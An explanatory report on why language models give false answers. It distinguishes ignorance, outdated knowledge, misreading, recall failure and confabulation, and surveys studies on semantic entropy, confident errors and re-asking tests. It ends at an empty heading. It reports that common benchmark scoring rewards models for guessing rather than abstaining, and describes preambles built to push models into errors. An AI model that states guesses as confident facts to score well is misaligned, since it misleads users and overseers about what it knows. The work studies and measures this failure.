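# Diagnosing Why a Language Model Gave a False Answer: Ignorance, Misreading or Confabulation

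## The possible causes of a false answer

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of writing encodes many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, which the model can produce without consulting a document or a search engine. Models also produce falsehoods, often in the same fluent and assured style. People usually call these "hallucinations", a term that covers errors with different causes. A model may lack the fact, have an old version of it, answer a different question from the one the user meant, or have the right fact and fail to produce it.

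A false answer rarely reveals its cause. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in 2026. Its answer was Tuchel. The correct answer was Luis Enrique, who had been coach since July 2023 and, according to White (2026) in *PSG boss Luis Enrique preparing for shock Barcelona return*, still was in December 2026. The error has several possible explanations. Thomas Tuchel coached PSG from August 2018 to December 2020, so the model may have retrieved an old fact. The year in the question may have had no effect on the output. Or the model may have had nothing definite to retrieve and produced a name that often appears near the club's.

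Llama-2's training data run to about September 2022, ten months before Luis Enrique's appointment, so the weights could not have held the right answer. The explanation that the model repeated an old fact also needs amending, because a model that reproduced the state of the world at the end of its training would have answered Christophe Galtier. He was in charge by then, Tuchel had been gone for almost two years, and Mauricio Pochettino had come and gone in between. The training text may have held far more about Tuchel's two and a half seasons than about Galtier's first two months, but we can't tell from a one-word answer whether that is why the model said "Tuchel".

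### Causes and their tests

An answer is false if it doesn't match the facts at the time of asking, whatever produced it. Each possible cause has a corresponding counterfactual question, which is whether supplying the fact, clarifying the question or rephrasing it would have changed the answer.

| Cause | Definition | What would have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The weights do not hold the needed fact | Supplying the fact; other changes can give the right answer only by luck |
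| Outdated knowledge | The weights hold a fact that was true in the training data and has since changed | Supplying the current fact; moving the question back in time makes the same answer true |
| Misreading | The model answers a question other than the one the asker intended | Clarifying the question, without adding facts about the answer |
| Recall failure | The weights hold the fact, but the model does not produce it when asked in this way | Rephrasing the question, with the same meaning and no hints |
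| Confabulation | The model produces a specific answer with no stored fact to support it | Supplying the fact; rephrasing may only exchange one false answer for another |

Supplying the fact is the weakest of these tests, because a line in the prompt stating that Luis Enrique coaches PSG would probably correct the answer whether the cause was ignorance, outdated knowledge, confabulation or recall failure. Changes that leave the fact out are more useful for identifying the cause.

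A test for outdated knowledge is to change the year in the question. Tuchel is the correct answer for who coached PSG in 2019, but getting this right proves little, since a model that names Tuchel for every year will also be right about 2019. If it also names Tuchel for 2017, when Unai Emery was coach, the model is ignoring the year, and the problem lies in how it processes the question. If it names Emery for 2017 and Tuchel for 2019, the evidence for outdated knowledge is much stronger.

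A test for misreading should check whether clarifying the question changes the answer, whether or not the new answer is correct. The asker could have told Llama-2 that the question concerned 2026 and that its training data might stop earlier. Even then, Llama-2 could have named Luis Enrique only by a lucky guess. At best it would have declined to answer, which would still have been evidence that it had first answered a different question. Clarifying and rephrasing also overlap. When the original wording is ambiguous, a paraphrase may accidentally remove the ambiguity, and a misreading is then mistaken for a recall failure.

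An association-driven error, in which a strong learned link between the subject and a wrong answer produces the falsehood, can fall under more than one of the table's categories. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and the same link yields a true answer when the question is where Obama studied. The model may well have learned the right birthplace too. "Tuchel" could be such an error, given how much text mentions him alongside PSG.

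The labels describe three separate things: what the weights hold, which question the model answered, and how it arrived at its output. One answer can therefore have two labels. If the year had no effect on Llama-2's output, for example, the model misread the question, but it was also ignorant, because its weights held no coach for 2026. A model with outdated knowledge is always ignorant of the current fact too, because the fact changed after training. A diagnosis that picks only one label from the table will often leave out another that applies.

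Ignorance and confabulation are especially easy to confuse. Ignorance is a state of the model's weights, and confabulation is one thing the model can do in that state. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

### Why models guess

Yet models often guess even when told not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

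Part of their explanation lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit the model to the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, label each one. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. One simply counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. They then prove that

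err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is its error rate as a classifier, V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a classifier cannot identify a birthday that is missing from the training data, and err_IIV is large. The bound then implies that the model will generate errors even if its training text contained none.

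For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Facts seen once serve as a statistical proxy for facts never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

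Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage it. A right answer typically earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is more than abstaining earns, however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

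*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The similar accuracy suggests that the two models hold a comparable number of the facts and differ mainly in how they respond when they lack the answer. Anyone who counted only errors might instead take GPT-5-mini for the better-informed model.

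They also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who selects on accuracy would drop it.

They propose printing the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A right answer scores one point, abstaining scores zero, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, a mistake loses three points. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

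The proof and the incentive argument deserve different degrees of trust. The bound is a theorem, but it applies to pretrained models, and for arbitrary facts it relies on a stylised setting. The claim that grading leads developers to produce models that guess is plausible, and a survey of benchmarks and a few comparisons support it. Neither can identify which individual answers are guesses. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays look like guesses because they disagree. Llama-2's "Tuchel" might also be a guess, but the theory can't confirm that or rule it out.

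### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers call an unsupported guess "confabulation", but they disagree on what the term covers. They took it from medicine, where it describes patients filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. Three recent studies each measure it differently.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in generating text. For example, when asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRASG12 "C", which is right, and sometimes KRASG12 "D", which is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The paper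 explicitly sets aside errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The five causes in the table above don't cover these either, so a thorough diagnosis has to allow for them.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They ask a question repeatedly, varying the wording, the instructions and the settings for generating text. If every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If any response is right, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no response is right but some express uncertainty, they put the question in a separate class, which they do not count as hallucination.

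Kim and colleagues would therefore classify the Sotorasib case as a semantic illusion if one of the conditions they tested led the model to the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues use it as their standard example of a confabulation. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

Elbadry and colleagues look at neither variation nor rephrasing. They compare a single output with a dated list of everyone who has held the office. On facts that have changed since training, a name that matches no holder, past or present, is a confabulation. Their example is a model that named Bilić as coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when the coach was Jelavić. Tuchel, who is on PSG's list, counts as "stale recall". The same behaviour can thus earn three different verdicts:

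| Behaviour when asked for a current coach | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Elbadry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on some runs, wrong on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Depends on the name in the single output |
| The same former coach under every seed and wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Stale recall |
| The same name, never a coach of the club, under every seed and wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
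| Changing names, none of them ever a coach of the club | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The papers agree only on the last row. Another paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combines the cause and the symptom in one definition: the model answers without sufficient knowledge, and its answers are therefore arbitrary or conflict across repeated samples. This is convenient when the two occur together, but a model can lack a fact and still give the same wrong default answer every time.

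Diagnosis depends on the causal meaning of confabulation, which is a specific answer with no stored fact behind it. None of these procedures observes that directly. Varying answers suggest that the model has no stable fact behind them, but they can also come from a fact that it retrieves only some of the time. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge. Their labels depend on the rephrasings they try. Another paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so their confabulation rate is an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. A name missing from the official list may still have a strong learned association behind it. Bilić could be an example, if the model had linked Croatian football with a prominent Croatian name.

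### How a model recalls a fact

Because behaviour leaves these cases open, researchers also examine the computation that produces an answer. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates that vector by addition:

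*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *a* + *m*

The attention term *a* adds information from earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state of the last token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how this machinery completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They found three steps.

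1. Early layers enrich the subject. The hidden state at the subject's last token gathers many related attributes: for "Iron Man", words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" rank near the top when one converts the vector into vocabulary. In GPT-2, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, against less than 30% for attention updates.
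2. The relation, which is the part of the prompt that specifies what is wanted ("is owned by"), passes to the last token. Blocking this flow over a band of layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

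During the extraction step, attention raised the correct attribute to first place among candidate words, from an average rank of about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in only 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, so the route is typical but not universal.

Cheang and colleagues describe the same route by layer: early layers enrich the subject's representation, middle layers carry that information to the last token, and upper layers extract the answer. They extended the analysis to false answers in two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Association-driven errors followed nearly the same path as correct recall, while errors without a strong link to the subject relied on that path much less. The location of the first step is less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025)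 confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention layers contributed more in models built on Qwen.

Each cause could plausibly arise at a different point in this process. Under ignorance, enrichment would have no correct attribute to add. Under outdated knowledge, it would add an old one, such as Tuchel. In a recall failure, the right attribute would be present but extraction would miss it. In a misreading, the wrong request, or one without its year, would reach the last token. These are conjectures for experiments to test. Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, so their findings may not show where recall goes wrong.

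### Tools for examining hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a hidden state *h*. It computes a score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and the function σ converts *w*·*h* + *b* to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far *h* lies along it.

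Studies commonly evaluate probes and other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold an operator chooses.

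Patching copies a hidden state, or part of a layer's output, from one run of a model into another. Choe and colleagues first ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject, which damaged recall. They then restored one component of the noisy run to its clean value. The component's effect is the probability of the right answer with the restoration minus the probability without it.

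Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states, or removing it, while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. Like patching, it tests whether the model's answers depend on a property represented in those states. A probe cannot test this, because it may read the property very accurately even if the answers never depend on it.

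## Confidence and variation in the answers

The easiest evidence to collect about a false answer is in the output, and includes the probability the model assigned to the answer, how confidently it worded it, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again. A single answer of "Tuchel" reveals little about the cause, but the same answer ten times in a row, or ten different coaches, would narrow the possibilities.

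### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*P*(*s* | *x*) = *P*(*s*₁ | *x*) · *P*(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) · *P*(*s*₃ | *x*, *s*₁, *s*₂) · …

Each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, so researchers often average their logarithms or look only at the first token of the answer. Averaging doesn't help when the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes each version look doubtful. A related measure, P(True), avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and measuring the probability of "True".

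Stated confidence can be obtained without access to probabilities, by asking the model how sure it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of self-reported confidence varied strongly between settings. The scores may also mean different things in different models. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models for a confidence score after each response and told them to report 0 if they had given no factual answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals came with a 0. When two of Anthropic's Claude models refused without reporting 0, they typically gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly reflected confidence in the decision to decline.

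### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations. The method takes three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one.
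2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the main experiments another language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy:

SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

The sum runs over the groups *c*. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can set *P*(*c* | *x*) to the share of sampled answers that fall in group *c*. This count-based version performed about as well.

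Suppose a model is asked ten times to name PSG's coach, and it answers Tuchel five times, Pochettino three times and Galtier twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If nine answers are Tuchel and one is Galtier, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so ten answers of "Luis Enrique" would give 0, as would ten answers of "Tuchel".

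Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states.

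Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

A larger limitation for diagnosis is that nobody labelled why the answers were wrong, so the AUROC measures only how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. Their argument that confabulations are a principal category of errors is indirect. Semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, even though the classifier could in principle catch errors of every kind. But the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, so it may have been weak.

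Semantic entropy has had mixed results in later tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features. The rival detector's developers made this comparison, but Li and colleagues also found that detectors' performance depended on the task and the model.

### Errors that repeat

Models often repeat their mistakes, which is likely one reason the scores are uneven. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if it is the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. Using science and trivia questions, they tested how well detectors could distinguish these errors from correct answers in four models, and did the same for errors that varied between samples.

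| Detector | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The score for semantic entropy drops sharply almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors where the model's answers did not vary. It can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary. The drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative, since neither measure was used to select the errors. These errors resemble correct answers on every measure of confidence in the table.

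The problem may be worse in larger models. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore missed a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues do not establish why models repeat these errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. One of their results counts somewhat against the first explanation. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. One might expect more overlap if the errors came from widely copied text. However, the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned many of the right answers.

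Confabulations can also become consistent within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual responses and checked the claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the claim that started the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as claims that started a run.

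Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating what it has already written as a premise. Once a biography has put someone in the wrong city, for example, a particular local university may be the obvious continuation. The model can then name the same university every time without having stored any fact about that person's education. A web check can't confirm that the weights lacked the right fact, so some of these claims may be recall failures. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that unsupported answers vary.

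### Certain errors about known facts

A repeated error could still be a sign of ignorance if the model has a default answer for questions it can't handle. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues therefore looked for confident errors on facts the model could produce in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025). They counted a fact as known if the model gave exactly the right answer all six times, once by always picking the most probable token and five times by sampling.

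They then asked the same questions after one of two preambles. In the first, a child asks for help with a school project. The second, which contains spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test on which a guess is better than a blank. Some answers that had been right six times were now wrong.

To decide which of these errors were "certain", Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each they chose the threshold *T* that minimised

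(false answers with certainty above *T*) + (right answers with certainty below *T*)

The study set its certainty threshold using equal numbers of false and right answers. False answers are rarer in practice, so using the natural ratio would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain. Even with the higher threshold, between 10% and 40% of errors on known facts were above it.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, seemed to make models more confident in these errors. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

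Some errors will exceed any certainty threshold by chance, but chance can't explain why the same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under both preambles. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 27% of the questions that produced such errors under at least one preamble did so under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the figure was about 4%.

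Simhi and colleagues tested three methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain, based on sampling, entropy and token probability. All three missed a substantial share of these errors, and sampling did worst. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but would also suppress correct answers, many of which the model gives with low certainty even when it knows the fact.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treats knowledge and certainty as two separate axes, which gives four types of error:

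| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The top row contains what this report calls recall failures. The bottom row mixes several causes. An "uninformed guess" could be a confabulation, an outdated fact or a falsehood learned from the training text, because the test for knowledge only checks whether the model can give the answer listed as correct.

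The follow-up used a wider range of prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be truthful. The models gave wrong answers for between 4% and 14% of known facts, depending on the prompt, dataset and model. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The format may explain part of the effect, because the test for knowledge showed the model three example questions and the new prompts showed only one. Between 9% and 43% of the errors under ordinary prompts had high certainty.

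However, these errors are a small part of the total. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 7,356 trivia questions. It answered 15,829 correctly every time, but it got about 5% of those (about 800) wrong under ordinary prompts. On a set of real Google searches, questions it never got right outnumbered errors on known facts by about twenty to one. If six failures indicate a missing fact, ignorance was a much more common problem than errors on known facts for this model on these questions.

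The team used steering to test whether their division between known and unknown facts was real. They took the average difference between hidden states for right and false answers and added it to the model's states as it answered. This should help only if the weights store the right fact. Steering corrected 13–21% of errors on known trivia facts and 5–7% of errors on facts labelled unknown. The gap supports using the labels to divide errors into groups. Steering is much less useful for diagnosing a single answer, since it failed to correct about four in five errors even on known facts.

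### Sorting errors by consistency

*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by certainty alone. The researchers ask the model each question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears. They call the model's "belief state" confident if that answer appears all ten times and uncertain if it appears fewer than five times. They leave out the cases in between, which were relatively rare in most of the models they examined.

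They then trained a small neural network to predict the belief state from the hidden state at the end of one answer, so that a user doesn't have to sample ten. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.91 across eight models and two datasets. Omitting the middle cases made the task easier, and performance was close to chance when they tried to distinguish three states. A separate module detects errors by checking each answer against retrieved documents, and the network then sorts the false ones.

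In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked four models to choose between their own false answer and the right one. When the false answer came from the confident group, the models chose it again 73–86% of the time. When it came from the uncertain group, they chose it 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. We might expect a model that had stored the right fact to recognise it among the options, so chance performance fits ignorance. A strong preference for the false answer suggests that the model had learned something that favoured it. The researchers suggest misleading correlations or mistakes in the training data, but they did not trace any of these errors to their source.

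The other experiment used ALCUNA, a benchmark about entities that are new to the models. The weights can't hold the needed facts, so the errors are known in advance to come from ignorance. Between 79% and 99.7% of the errors fell in the uncertain group. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that ignorance usually makes a model's answers vary.

The rate also fell with size in all three model families. It fell from 95% in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 79% in the 27-billion version, from 98% to 86% between the small and large versions of Llama 3, and from 99.7% to 88% between those of Llama 3.1. Seven models from three families are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that errors which vary become rarer as models grow. It also suggests that spread is a less sensitive test of ignorance in larger models.

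### Questions whose cause is known

Şenol and colleagues also fixed causes in advance, on a larger scale and with newer models. In August 2026 they put 3,000 questions, 750 in each of four categories, to 14 models without search or extended reasoning. They gave each model a score from 0 to 1, a weighted average of three quantities: how often it declined or hedged (30%), how often it avoided an unqualified false answer (45%), and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer (25%).

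| Category | Why the answer should be unavailable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people, places, organisations, concepts and works | There is no fact to learn | Widest range of scores, 0.11 to 0.93 |
| Events after the training cutoff | The fact is too recent | 4.8% of responses were right and unqualified |
| Obscure true facts | The fact is probably rare in training text | Lowest average score, 0.40; 23.6% of responses were right and unqualified |
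| Documents with one value removed | The document lacks the value | Highest average score, 0.68, and narrowest range, 0.38 to 0.76 |

Of the four categories, the obscure facts test ignorance least well, because the models evidently knew many of them. The document questions are the best controlled. The models declined to answer 96.6% of them when the relevant value was missing, and when Şenol and colleagues restored the values, the models answered 99.2% of the matching questions correctly. The other categories have no such control, so a high score there could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

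Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on documents were almost unrelated to the others. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on documents. With 14 models the correlations are imprecise, but they give little reason to expect that a model that is cautious about its own knowledge will also notice when a document is missing information.

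Şenol and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature 0, so their results don't measure how much a model's answers vary. The results do show that a confident tone reveals little unless one knows which model is answering. GPT-4o mini gave unqualified false answers to 65% of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku to 11%. An unqualified answer from Claude 4.5 Haiku is therefore better evidence that the model has a stored fact to draw on than one from GPT-4o mini.

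The exact rates are less certain than the contrast. Şenol and colleagues classified responses with fixed rules, and a human check of 560 responses found that the rules missed many hedged answers and so understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. The four Claude models in the study still ranked in the top four places with human labels.

### What spread indicates about the cause

The causes differ in how much they should spread answers out, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

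| Cause | Expected pattern when the same prompt is repeated | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, leading to confabulation | Usually varied, sometimes identical | Errors about new entities; false claims later in a long answer |
| Recall failure | Varied or identical | Certain errors were 9–43% of errors on known facts |
| Association-driven error | Mostly identical | Inference: a strong link concentrates probability on one answer |
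| Outdated knowledge | Mostly identical | Inference: the model has a definite fact to retrieve |
| Misreading | Identical if the model settles on one reading, varied if it alternates | Inference, though some methods try to separate uncertainty about the question from missing knowledge |

High variation in the answers is thus moderate evidence of ignorance. The evidence is stronger when the question is clear and has only one right answer, because ambiguity and multiple right answers also make answers vary. Even then, the model may have the fact but retrieve it only some of the time, as in the Sotorasib example.

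Low spread is much harder to interpret, because training can lead a model to put most of its probability on one meaning whether that meaning is true or false. If Llama-2 named Tuchel ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy would be zero whether it had retrieved an old fact, followed a strong association or ignored the year. The entropy would also be zero for a correct answer repeated ten times. Models are right more often when they repeat themselves, but consistency can't show that a particular answer rests on a stored fact.

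Sampling more answers wouldn't remove the difficulty. More samples give a better estimate of the model's probabilities for one prompt, but those probabilities may favour the wrong answer. Raising the temperature would produce more variation, but it would do so even on questions the model usually answers correctly. Changing the prompt can reveal more because it can change the probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in response to one prompt and the Arctic fox in response to another. The second answer alone wouldn't have shown that the model could also produce the first.

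## Re-asking the question to test for stored knowledge

If a model answers a question wrongly but a reworded version correctly, its weights probably held the fact, whereas if no version produces the right answer, the fact is probably missing. Several research teams have used this reasoning to test whether an error comes from recall failure or ignorance, but they disagree on how often and under what conditions a model must be right to count as knowing a fact. Their choice of criteria greatly affects how many errors they attribute to ignorance. One study's figures imply that missing facts account for more than 80% of the errors that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 makes on trivia questions. Another study, which included the same model and drew partly on the same source of questions, failed to find a right answer for only about 38% of errors.

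### Six attempts at one question

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called WACK, for "Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge", which sampled five answers to each question. It treated a fact as known if at least four answers were right and as unknown if none was, and set aside questions with one, two or three right answers. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) later made the rule stricter.

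The stricter version tested three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, starting from 30,000 trivia questions and 30,000 real Google searches. Each prompt began with three example questions and their answers. The model made six attempts at each question, as in the later work on certain errors. A fact counted as known if all six were right, and an error counted as ignorance if none was. The study left out the roughly 5% of questions that fell in between. It would also have left out the Sotorasib question, which a model answers correctly only on some runs.

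The labels depended little on the details of the test. On 1,000 trivia questions, versions with different temperatures, numbers of samples, answer lengths and example questions agreed on 92–94% of labels on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when the prompt contained no examples. The high overall agreement makes the test repeatable, but the labels could still be wrong because every version might miss the same stored facts.

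Simhi and colleagues then asked the models the known questions again, after one of four preambles. The "truthful" preamble asked for accurate answers, and the "persona" preamble asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The third was the story of Alice and Bob's hard test. The "snowballing" preamble gave three example questions with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. After examples like these, Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of united Germany, although it had answered Helmut Kohl with the neutral prompt.

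Finally, they added an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text" and tried it on 500 errors of each type. The ranges below cover the three models and both sets of questions.

| Preamble | Known facts answered wrongly | Errors on known facts that the instruction corrected | Ignorance errors that it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
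| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice and Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The instruction was far more effective on known facts in every combination, but part of this contrast comes from how the study formed the groups. The study counted a fact as known only if the model had already answered the question correctly six times, so anything that offsets the preamble can bring the right answer back. Questions went into the ignorance group only after six failures. The result shows that the labels predict which errors a prompt can fix, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence about what the model's weights store.

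The highest correction rates also depended on the exact wording of the instruction. The rate for Mistral's snowballing errors fell from about 50% to 16–18% with a nearly synonymous instruction. The small share of ignorance errors that the instruction corrected may have been mislabelled, as Simhi and colleagues suggest, or the model may have guessed right on its next try.

### Recognising the two types from hidden states

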